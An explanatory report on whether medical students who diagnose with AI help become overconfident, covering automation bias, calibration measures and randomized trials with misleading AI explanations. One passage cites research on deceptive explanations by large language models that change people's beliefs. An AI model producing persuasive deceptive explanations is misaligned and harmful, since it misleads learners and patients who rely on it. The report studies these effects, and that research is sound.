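# Overconfidence and Over-Reliance When Medical Students Diagnose with AI

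## Diagnosis with an AI adviser: the claim and the basic concepts

Diagnosis means deciding which disease explains a patient's symptoms. Medical students learn it over several years, first from written cases and later at the bedside. They have long turned to textbooks, classmates and senior doctors for help, and many now also consult an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some use a decision-support tool, which is software that suggests a diagnosis, a list of diagnoses or a finding on an image, while a person makes the decision. Others type the case into a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a type of AI that produces text in response to a written request.

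The worry about this arrangement is a testable claim that learners who get AI help but no human feedback can score lowest while feeling most certain. Human feedback means correction or explanation from a teacher, a coach or a supervising clinician, and "AI-only learners" are people who have the AI but not this feedback. The combination of low accuracy and high certainty matters more than either alone, because a doctor who is wrong and sure goes ahead with the treatment instead of ordering another test or calling a senior colleague, as an unsure doctor would.

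### Three parts that need different evidence

The claim has three parts, which concern accuracy, confidence and feedback. A study can support any one of them without settling the others.

To test the accuracy part, researchers give the same cases to learners with and without the AI and count the correct answers. If learners keep the AI during the final test, their scores reflect the learner and the software together, so a weak learner can score well with good software. An unaided test, taken without AI, measures what learners can do alone.

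Researchers measure confidence separately, by asking learners how sure they are of each answer. A learner whose accuracy has risen from 50% to 75% should feel more confident, so higher confidence is not a fault in itself. Overconfidence means that average stated confidence exceeds actual accuracy. To detect it, researchers need both measurements from the same people on the same cases, and they can compare the two in more than one way.

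The part of the claim about feedback is the most demanding to test, because a trial that varies only the AI cannot support it. The full test has four groups: learners with neither AI nor feedback, with feedback alone, with AI alone, and with both. On the strong reading of the claim, the AI-only group does worse than all the others, including the learners who had no help. On a weaker reading, it does worse only than the group with both AI and feedback, which would be unsurprising, since feedback probably helps learners whether or not they use AI. The word "can" also makes the claim modest, since one sound demonstration would show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

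The evidence so far is mixed. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial with 111 first- and second-year medical students, in which misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and the students' confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Yet in another randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. A commentary, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, compares two other studies that seem to conflict, one finding a good effect of AI on learners and the other a bad one, and suggests supervision by experienced clinicians as the likeliest explanation. This is a reasonable guess, but the two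 studies may differ in much besides supervision.

### How a diagnosis is reached, and where an AI enters

A clinician gathers findings from the patient's story, the examination and first tests, then lists the diseases that could explain them (the differential diagnosis). The clinician then looks for evidence to distinguish between these diseases and commits to one. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez describe two phases, forming hypotheses and testing them, and note that the process is iterative because the clinician can return to the list after seeing a test result.

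A case from a test of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO shows how much a diagnosis depends on the list of possible causes. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the system by 字母榜, describes a patient who had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working on its own, concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and settled on a combination of factors that missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with two facts from the history, a gastric bypass operation and a diet with very little fruit. It proposed scurvy and requested a blood vitamin C test, which no one would order without first thinking of scurvy. The test confirmed the diagnosis.

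MAI-DxO is a single LLM playing five doctors, whose roles follow the same steps. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as evidence comes in. Another picks the tests, at most three per round. A third argues against whichever diagnosis the others favour by pointing to findings that do not fit, which should catch them when they settle on a disease too early. The remaining two watch costs and check the work. When the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had sometimes stayed with a first impression for too long when working alone, as human beginners also do.

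AI may assist a student at any of these steps. Image-reading software helps with the findings by marking a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray or printing an interpretation above an electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Other software takes the findings as given and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. A chatbot can do all of this, from suggesting what to ask the patient to naming the disease, and explain its answer in fluent prose. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez argue that the effect on a student's reasoning depends on the stage at which the AI is used. A student who receives a list of diagnoses before making one loses a chance to form hypotheses and check them against the findings, which was the decisive step in the scurvy case.

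The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes qualified clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, which they accept, reject or revise. It adds that this arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they often do not. Medical students in the same position have to review work they have not yet learned to do.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

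Medicine has adopted two terms from research on how people behave around automated systems, which began in aviation and other fields long before LLMs existed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system because it is usually reliable.

A commission error is a mistake made by following wrong advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an example from a trial with deliberately planted errors. Physicians in Lahore read about a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that grew worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI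 suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control movement die, and cited an electromyogram (a recording of electrical activity in the muscles) that the physicians had never received. The case contained everything needed to reject this advice, and a physician who writes down ALS anyway has made a commission error.

As an example of complacency, imagine a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who reads chest X-rays at night with software that marks possible tumours. For two months, the marks have been correct and the unmarked X-rays have been clean. One night, while the emergency department is on the phone, the resident looks at an unmarked X-ray for only three seconds and misses a small tumour behind the heart. This is an omission error, a miss that occurs because the system raised no alarm.

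The two overlap more than these examples suggest. Suppose the resident had studied the film carefully, noticed something faint, and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The miss would be the same, but the resident would have made it by taking the missing mark as advice and following it, which is automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) lists both omission and commission errors among the results of automation bias when decision aids are imperfect. Researchers therefore can't tell from a count of missed tumours which of the two was responsible.

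Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both phenomena, which researchers had mostly treated as unrelated, and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping processes in which attention is central. Their reasoning is roughly that people have limited attention and direct it where they expect it to be useful. When an aid is nearly always right, checking it seems like wasted effort, so people turn to other pressing tasks. They then only glance at the raw evidence, or look at it without much thought, and rely on the machine's output instead. Usually nothing bad happens. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe the result as partly "learned carelessness", because people learn to check less each time an unchecked answer turns out well.

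Several conditions make over-reliance more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for attention, as it does on a hospital ward. AHRQ adds high reliability as a condition, because people who rarely see errors become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. It also lists time pressure and heavy workload as conditions for automation bias. Hospitals often bring in AI tools to reduce staff workload, but AHRQ points out that staff may get that relief only by reviewing the output less carefully.

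In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams. The decision aids they covered did not argue for their answers in confident prose, so the findings may not apply unchanged to chatbots, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to resist a chatbot's advice more easily.

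### Why a novice is in a different position

If experts are as susceptible as beginners, a special worry about students needs its own argument. In the editorial *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, Nguyen (2024) argues that students and residents are inclined to assume the AI is right because they lack experience, often lack confidence in their own skills, and have grown up comfortable with technology. Nguyen also cites studies in which people with more experience of a task gave less weight to an algorithm's output. The point about growing up with technology is plausible but unproven. The point about experience has some support in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear disease in which wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. Janhonen and colleagues, by contrast, hold that experts are no less prone to complacency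 than amateurs.

Both can be right, because checking advice requires a person to look at it closely and to know enough to see what is wrong. The attention account explains why people fail to look, which even experts can do. But an expert who does look at the Lahore case will see at once that weakness worsening through the day, together with those antibodies, points away from ALS. A second-year student can give the same page full attention and still find the suggestion convincing. Telling that student to be more careful will do little, since carelessness was not the problem. In a sense, the student is sensibly deferring to a source that probably knows more.

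A student can doubt their own ability and still be very sure of an answer that came from somewhere else. So there is no contradiction in the claim that Nguyen's students trust the AI because they doubt themselves, while AI-only learners are supposed to feel most certain.

Beginners also have less experience of being wrong. A senior doctor remembers patients whose apparent indigestion was a heart attack or whose apparent migraine was a bleed, and those memories prompt doubt in similar cases. A study from outside medicine gives an idea of how lacking this experience may affect confidence. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people judged which of two texts a human had written and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2) and without it (4.3), but feedback changed which answers people were confident about. Participants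 who had received feedback were mostly right when they felt most certain, while those without it made the most errors at that level of certainty and did worse than chance. Spotting machine-written text is very different from diagnosis, and people start with few reliable cues for it, so the size of the effect may not transfer.

### How common the tools are, and how good

Figures on student use vary with the country and the question. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite a survey of 438 students in Austria, in which 80% had used AI for their studies or assignments, and one in Nigeria, in which 44% reported using it during clinical training. The Austrian students mostly asked for explanations of concepts and answers to questions about medical content, so these numbers do not measure how many students diagnose with AI. In a more relevant study, of the diagnostic tool Glass AI, 96% of the medical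 students said the tool increased their confidence in diagnosis, but that does not show whether their diagnoses were more accurate.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81% for qualified US doctors, but that counts "any awareness or use" of AI. 72% said they had built at least one AI application into their practice. The most common was summarizing research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. 70% were somewhat or very concerned that current students and residents will lose skills because of AI, while 28% had that concern about themselves. These are opinions, and people tend to see a risk more readily in others than in themselves.

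Current models working alone diagnose hard written cases very well. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) covers an essay in the medical journal JAMA that collects comparisons between models and physicians. In one, OpenAI's o3 reached the correct final diagnosis in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI, and they concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. On October 22, 2026, the journal Science published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. 字母榜 puts its accuracy at about 83% on 304 difficult cases from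 the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that this was also a simulation. The 83% figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy in an ordinary clinic, where most cases are easier and patients tell their stories in no particular order.

An adviser this accurate has both benefits and drawbacks for a learner. At 83% accuracy, it is wrong in about one hard case out of six, which is often enough to keep a student alert if somebody points out the errors. If it were right 98% of the time, a student who saw ten cases a week would get one bad suggestion every five weeks, and without feedback might not notice even that one. The student would have very few chances to practise doubting the adviser.

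The adviser's high accuracy also limits when the first part of the claim can hold. A learner who solves 36% of cases alone but copies an adviser that solves 83% will score 83%. AI-only learners can therefore come last only if the adviser is wrong on the test cases, the learners use it badly, or the examiner takes it away. If the examiner takes it away, the confidence they built while copying may have been about right for working with the adviser but far too high for working alone.

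## How to measure whether confidence matches accuracy

When cases have known diagnoses, researchers can measure accuracy by counting correct answers. Confidence is harder to measure because students have to report it themselves, and their answers depend on how researchers ask.

### Asking learners how sure they are

In many studies, learners rate their confidence after every case. Some studies use a percentage, the learner's estimate of the chance that the diagnosis is right. Others use a scale of 3, 5 or 10 points with words at the ends, such as "very uncertain" and "very certain". Researchers can also ask learners only once, at the end, how many cases they think they got right. This can show whether someone is overconfident overall, but not which answers they doubted.

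Researchers can check confidence directly against accuracy when students give it as a percentage. If a student reports 70% confidence on many cases, about 70% of those diagnoses should be right. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a definite level of accuracy, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that such a rating means little outside its own experiment. Before researchers can subtract accuracy from the rating, they have to assume what percentage each point on the scale stands for.

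Researchers who measure confidence on a rating scale usually assume that its points are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had physicians rate their confidence from 1 to 7, then converted 1 to 0%, 4 to 50% and 7 to 100%, with the other ratings evenly spaced between them. Suppose a physician picks 6 to mean "I'd be right in about seven out of ten cases like this", and is right that often. The conversion turns the 6 into 83%, so the physician looks about 13 points overconfident even though their confidence matches their accuracy.

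Low confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) gave interns chest X-rays with five possible diagnoses and a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then multiplied the ratings by ten. An intern who guesses blindly will be right about one time in five, so the accurate rating would be 2, but someone with no idea may well choose 0. Others may choose 5 because, as Staal and colleagues note, people tend to choose the middle of a scale. Ratings also depend on people's habits, and *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early observation that some people are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are.

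Point scales are still useful for comparing groups. If researchers assign learners to groups at random, personal habits should roughly average out, so a higher average rating in one group probably reflects a real difference. But whether either group is overconfident still depends on the conversion.

### Four measures and two learners

In the formulas below, *f* is the confidence a learner states in an answer, written as a fraction, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

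**Overconfidence gap** = mean of *f* − mean of *c*

The mean of *c* is the learner's accuracy, so a positive gap means the learner is overconfident and a negative gap means the learner is underconfident. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a learner who is far too sure on some cases and far too doubtful on others can have a gap of zero.

A **calibration curve** reveals such cancelling. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence and plot the share of right answers in each group against that confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, because they get 60% right when they say 60% and 90% right when they say 90%. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. Researchers need many answers to plot the curve, because a group of three can't give a meaningful percentage.

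**Brier score** = mean of (*f* − *c*)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Squaring gives confident mistakes more weight. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.36 for one at 60%.

**Discrimination** = mean of *f* on right answers − mean of *f* on wrong answers

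Discrimination is about whether the learner feels less sure when wrong, whatever their general level of confidence.

Suppose two learners each diagnose ten cases. Learner A gets six right, reporting 80% confidence on those and 40% on the other four. A's average confidence is 64% and accuracy is 60%, so the gap is +4 points. A's Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.088, and discrimination is 80 − 40 = 40 points. Learner B gets five right and reports 90% confidence on every case. B's gap is +40 points, the Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41, and discrimination is zero.

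A has only one more right answer than B, but A is much safer to work with. Suppose both call a senior doctor whenever they are less than 70% sure. A calls about exactly the four cases A got wrong, while B never calls. Raising the threshold to 95% doesn't help, because B would then call about all ten. No threshold works for B, because B is equally confident in right and wrong diagnoses. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* cites research linking overconfidence to fewer requests for tests, while underconfidence can lead to unnecessary tests.

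A teacher might tell B to be more modest. If B then says 50% every time, the gap disappears and the Brier score improves to 0.25, but B still can't tell which five answers are wrong. The table adds this modest version of B and an example from Fleming and Lau of a person who gets 60% of answers right and reports 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones.

| Learner | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Brier score | Discrimination |
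|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | +4 | 0.088 | 40 |
| B | 50% | 90% | +40 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B, saying 50% every time | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fleming and Lau's example | 60% | 86% | +26 | 0.262 | 10 |

The person in the last row is badly overconfident, yet a supervisor who knew their habits could catch every wrong answer by checking the ones rated 80%. Researchers often measure how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Learner A and the person in the last row both score 1, while B scores 0.5, the same as random ratings.

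The Brier score combines both kinds of failing, and researchers can split it into three parts:

Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + *C* − *R*

Here *a* is overall accuracy. *C* is the calibration error, the average squared distance between each level of confidence and the share of right answers at that level. *R* is the resolution, the average squared distance between those shares and overall accuracy. It is large when success rates differ widely between levels of confidence. The sum is 0.24 + 0.088 − 0.24 for A and 0.25 + 0.16 − 0 for B. A has some calibration error, from being too doubtful when right and too sure when wrong, that the small gap of 4 points does not show.

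### What the published numbers can hide

Papers use the word "calibration" for different calculations. Staal and colleagues reported R², which measures how closely each intern's average confidence followed their accuracy across the group of interns. R² would be 1 even if every intern were exactly 30 points too confident, so a reader also needs the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Liu and Wu defined calibration as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, but the score depends heavily on the order of averaging. Learner A scores 0.28 if one takes the difference on each case and then averages, but 0.04 if one averages confidence and accuracy first. The best group in Liu and Wu's experiment scored 0.04 with 72% of diagnoses right. To get that score case by case, the physicians would have needed almost no confidence in nearly every wrong diagnosis. The figure is therefore probably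 a difference between averages, which does not show whether the physicians knew which diagnoses were wrong.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data and found that simple measures of discrimination give higher scores when the task is easier. An AI that makes cases easier could therefore seem to improve learners' self-knowledge. The measures also need many answers per person. When Rahnev calculated them separately from odd and even trials, the two sets of scores agreed well with at least 100 trials but poorly with 50 (average correlations of 0.86 and 0.42). Liu and Wu's study and the final test in Staal and colleagues' study each used ten cases. Ten cases per person can be enough to compare group averages, but not to judge one student. A student who gets all ten right with AI help has no discrimination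 score, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found weak discrimination among 246 people who each used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. On a scale from 0 ("unsure") to 100 ("certain"), their average confidence was 82.5 on right answers and 77.0 on wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.62, and for 36 people, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The participants were not diagnosing patients, but their ratings look much more like B's than A's.

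### Confidence in the answer, in oneself and in the AI

So far, "confidence" has meant confidence in a particular answer. Studies also use the word for confidence in one's own skill, as when a student expects to diagnose well without help, and for confidence in the AI. The three can vary independently. For example, a student may doubt their own ability but be sure of an answer because it came from the AI.

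Fernandes and colleagues measured all three. Before and after the test, participants estimated how many of the 20 problems they could solve without the AI, and the average hardly changed (11.64 before, 11.61 after). Their estimate of the AI's own score rose from 16.54 to 17.74. A researcher who asked only about participants' own skill would have missed this increase in their confidence in the AI.

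The same data suggest that participants may have been overconfident because they overestimated the AI. They thought they had solved 16.5 problems with its help, but they had solved 13.0. They overestimated the AI, which averaged 13.65 when working alone, by a similar amount. Many had copied its answers, so they may have judged their own results by what they believed about the AI.

Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI may have opposite effects. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities evaluated its output more actively. A survey question such as "How confident did you feel using the tool?" mixes the two kinds of confidence. Similarly, the students who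 reported more confidence in the Glass AI study may have felt more skilled or merely better supported.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people became less confident in themselves when the AI became less accurate. They made more mistakes when working with the AI, and the feedback on those mistakes lowered their confidence.

### When higher confidence is justified

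Confidence should rise when AI help raises accuracy, so researchers have to compare the two increases. The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, with 452 people, allows this because it included a group without AI. That group solved 9.71 problems on average and believed they had solved 13.62. The group with AI solved 13.31 and believed they had solved 17.13. AI users thought they had solved about 3.5 more problems than the others did, close to the actual difference of 3.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by almost four problems.

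Koch describes the gap between confidence and accuracy as widening with AI. The first experiment fits that claim, but it had no control group of its own and used people from an older study for comparison. The averages from the second experiment don't support the claim. A fairer conclusion is that people were already overconfident and remained so with AI.

### Hard cases make almost everyone look overconfident

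When questions get harder, confidence usually falls by less than accuracy does, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The interns in the X-ray experiment got 65% of the easy cases right with an average confidence of 6.34 out of 10, so they were almost perfectly calibrated if their ratings can be read as percentages. On the difficult cases they got 40% right with an average confidence of 5.41, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 points. The test had only two difficult cases, but *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites the same pattern among practising doctors.

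Some apparent overconfidence comes from how examiners choose cases. For example, among 100 patients with the same early symptoms, 80 might have a common disease and 20 a rare one. A student who diagnoses the common disease every time with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 100 diagnoses are correct. If an examiner tests the student on only the 20 rare cases, the same answers score zero and the student seems overconfident by 80 percentage points.

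In trials of wrong AI advice, researchers choose cases on which the advice will mislead people, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy on those cases doesn't mean that learners are as overconfident in ordinary work. The useful comparison is with learners who see the same cases without the advice.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The claim about AI-only learners resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with the least skill overestimate themselves the most. In the original 1999 study of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves on average at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack the knowledge to answer well also can't tell when they have answered badly.

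However, the same pattern can appear when nobody has better insight than anyone else. Suppose everyone in a class guesses that they scored 60%. Students who scored 40% have overestimated by 20 points, and students who scored 80% have underestimated by 20. Luck adds to the effect through regression to the mean. The bottom quarter on any test includes some students who had a bad day, and if they estimate their usual score, they appear to overestimate themselves.

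In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave pattern puzzles to 151 students and graduates. They tried to remove the effect of luck by ranking people's skill on one set of puzzles and comparing their scores with their self-estimates on another. The least skilled still overestimated themselves most. But when people rated their confidence after each puzzle, poor performers were less confident than good ones. Poor performers were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though no worse than their limited knowledge of the puzzles would predict. In a statistical model, the low scores themselves accounted for almost all of the overestimation.

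Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, reached a conclusion closer to the original one. They tested about 3,500 people on grammar and a similar number on logic, and compared two mathematical models. In one, everyone is equally good at judging whether an answer is right, and estimates lean towards what people expected of themselves beforehand. In the other, low scorers are worse judges of their own answers, and this model fitted both tests better. In its best fit to the logic test, a person with the lowest possible score misjudges half of their answers, no better than tossing a coin, and a person with a perfect score misjudges 35%.

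The two teams agree that low scorers are worse at recognizing their own errors, but disagree about how much this explains the inflated self-estimates. Jansen and colleagues had larger samples but relied on one overall estimate per person. Fleming and Lau warn that such estimates can't separate general optimism from an inability to spot errors. McIntosh and colleagues collected ratings for each answer, which are better suited to separating the two. For patients, the cause of the inflated estimates matters less than the failure to recognize errors, because a student who can't recognize a wrong diagnosis won't ask for help with it.

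Fernandes and colleagues found that, among people using ChatGPT, the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared in a model that allowed for such statistical effects. The pattern was still visible when they simply sorted people by score. The 110 lowest scorers overestimated themselves by 4.5 problems and the 22 highest by 1.7. A study of medical students that compares only the bottom and top quarters could easily report the effect where a better analysis would find none.

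The claim that AI-only learners had the lowest scores and the highest confidence also goes further than the Dunning-Kruger effect, because it reverses the usual order of confidence. Low scorers normally overestimate themselves but still feel less sure than high scorers. Among the interns reading X-rays, average confidence was 5.4 in the lowest-scoring quarter and 6.8 in the highest-scoring quarter.

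## How AI explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy

AI-only learners would reverse this order only if the AI lowered their accuracy while raising their confidence. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came close to showing this in a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez summarize the same trial.

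### A trial with correct and misleading explanations

*Study* (Solan, 2026) tested medical students who had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers assigned 37 students to each of three groups. The control group saw no explanations, the second group saw a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and the third saw a misleading one.

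The researchers kept the explanations similar in length and format. They wrote the misleading ones to be plausible, often by drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate premises, so a student who checked every fact might find nothing wrong. The students also rated their confidence on a 3-point scale.

| Group | Right answers | Mean confidence | Share of wrong answers on the AI's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|
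| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct explanations | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading explanations | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

The last column shows how often students who answered incorrectly chose the option that the misleading explanation promoted. The first two groups never saw that explanation, so their figures show how often students chose that option without it.

With misleading explanations, 9% of answers were right, compared with 21% in the control group (odds ratio about 0.36). Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about half a point, on wrong answers as well as right ones.

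The groups also differed in discrimination. Students with correct explanations were more confident when right than when wrong, while misled students were about equally confident either way. Teng and colleagues describe this as "no evidence of confidence calibration". But at 9% accuracy, a misled student had only two or three right answers out of 25, so a small difference in confidence could easily have gone unnoticed.

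### Were the students guessing?

The control group got 21% of the multiple-choice questions right, so it may have been guessing. Solan doesn't give the number of answer options, but the results suggest five. Guessing among five options would produce about 20% right answers and put about 25% of the errors on each wrong option. In the control group, 25% of the errors fell on the option that the misleading explanations promoted. With four options, guessing would produce about 25% right answers and put about a third of the errors on that option.

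The questions were therefore probably too hard for these students, who had little diagnostic skill to lose on them. The misled group's answers fit this reading. In that group, 91% of answers were wrong and 70% of the wrong answers followed the AI, so about 64% of all answers followed it. The students got a quarter of the remaining 36% right (9 out of 36), which is what guessing among the other four options would produce. When the control group chose something other than the AI's wrong option, it was right 26% of the time. The misled students were no worse than the control group at choosing among the other options. They scored lower because most of their guesses went to the AI's wrong option.

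The finding is therefore narrower than it first appears, but still worrying. Students who have no idea what is wrong with a patient ought to notice that and ask someone, but in this trial they adopted an argument that was not their own and became more confident.

Some misleading explanations persuaded far more students than others. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the AI's wrong option, compared with 18% of the control group. On the questions with less persuasive explanations, 42% chose it, compared with 23% of the control group. Control students chose these options about as often as chance would predict, so the options were not especially tempting without the explanations.

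### Why correct explanations did not help

If students had followed correct explanations as readily as misleading ones, about 64% of the second group's answers would have been right, but only 23% were. The students had apparently read the explanations, since their confidence rose. They also chose the option that the misleading explanations supported in about 23% of their answers, so the pattern still looks close to guessing.

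The correct explanations may have pointed to an answer less plainly than the incorrect ones. A text can accurately explain how a blocked bile duct turns the skin yellow and still leave the student to work out which of five diseases is causing the blockage. A text written to promote a wrong diagnosis has to make that diagnosis clear. If the explanations differed in this way, the asymmetry comes from how the researchers wrote them, and students might follow correct and incorrect advice equally readily when both name a diagnosis.

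Another possibility is that misleading arguments are easier to make persuasive, because a writer who wants to mislead can choose whichever argument sounds best, while an honest writer has to give the real reason, which may be complicated. Consistent with this, an experiment outside medicine found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did (Danry, 2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*).

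Lack of knowledge may also be part of why the students didn't use a correct explanation, but it can't be the only reason, because they readily used a misleading one.

Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these learners and this task, the harm from AI falsehoods is "more potent and robust" than the benefit of correct guidance. Their data support this for the explanations they wrote. Correct AI help can still help students in other settings, since students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*.

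### Lowest score, but hardly the highest confidence

The misled group clearly scored lowest. It also had the highest average confidence, but only by 0.02 points over the group given correct explanations. Each group gave 925 answers, so the difference would have disappeared if 19 of the misled group's ratings had been one point lower. The trial supports the claim that misled students were as confident as those given correct explanations, but not that they were more confident.

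The difference in overconfidence is larger. If the confidence scale ran from 1 to 3 and its points stood for 0%, 50% and 100%, the control group's average confidence would be 21%, the same as its accuracy. The correctly advised group would be overconfident by 22 points (45% confidence, 23% accuracy) and the misled group by 37 points (46% confidence, 9% accuracy). The sizes of these gaps depend on the assumed conversion, and the control group's match may be a coincidence. The order of the three groups doesn't depend on the conversion, because the misled group had the lowest accuracy and was at least as confident as the other two.

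The trial compared learners who had neither AI nor feedback with learners who had only an AI adviser, which was always right for one group and always wrong for the other. No group had human feedback, so the trial can't show whether a teacher would have prevented the overconfidence, or whether students with a teacher and no AI would have felt less sure.

Real advisers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose an AI gave correct explanations for 80% of such questions and misleading ones for the rest, and students reacted to each as they did in the trial. They would get about 20% of the questions right (0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 9), almost the same as students with no AI, but their average confidence would be about 1.9, compared with 1.42 for students with no AI. Students might become warier after noticing a few bad explanations, but without feedback they would have to notice them on their own.

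The study also had no group that received the AI's answer without an explanation, and no group that received the same text from a textbook. Confidence may therefore have risen because of the reasoning in the text, the AI's authority, or simply having some information when the alternative was a blind guess.

Solan reports that the researchers acknowledge further limits. The study's explanations were either completely correct or completely incorrect, which may exaggerate the effect of real AI output, since that is usually a mixture. All the students were at an early stage of training and came from one geographic area. The published version was an early, unedited one that might contain errors.

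### Residents who kept their answer but felt surer

A study of more advanced learners, using real images, found a milder form of the same pattern. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, read mammograms (breast X-rays). They rated each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

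Ten residents first read all the images, covering 223 breasts, without AI. Four weeks later they read them again, and this time they could see their own earlier ratings and the output of BreastView, a program that marks suspicious areas and gives a level of suspicion from "no findings" to "high". This produced 2,230 pairs of readings.

The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence rating in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, raising the average from 3.95 to 4.16. In 325 readings (14.6%), the resident changed only the confidence rating.

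Whether accuracy improved depends on the measure. The residents' exact agreement with two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 216 changes in category, 131 moved the resident's rating closer to the experts' and 80 moved it further away. But of the breasts that the experts had placed in category 4 or 5, residents also placed 82.3% in that range, up from 72.0%, with no increase in false alarms. Doctors consider a biopsy in these categories, so this would be a useful gain, although the standard was the experts' opinion and not a confirmed diagnosis of cancer.

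The greater weakness is that no group read the images a second time without AI. Seeing an image again, along with their earlier answer, may by itself make people surer. The residents had also gained four more weeks of experience. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the rise in confidence to the AI alone.

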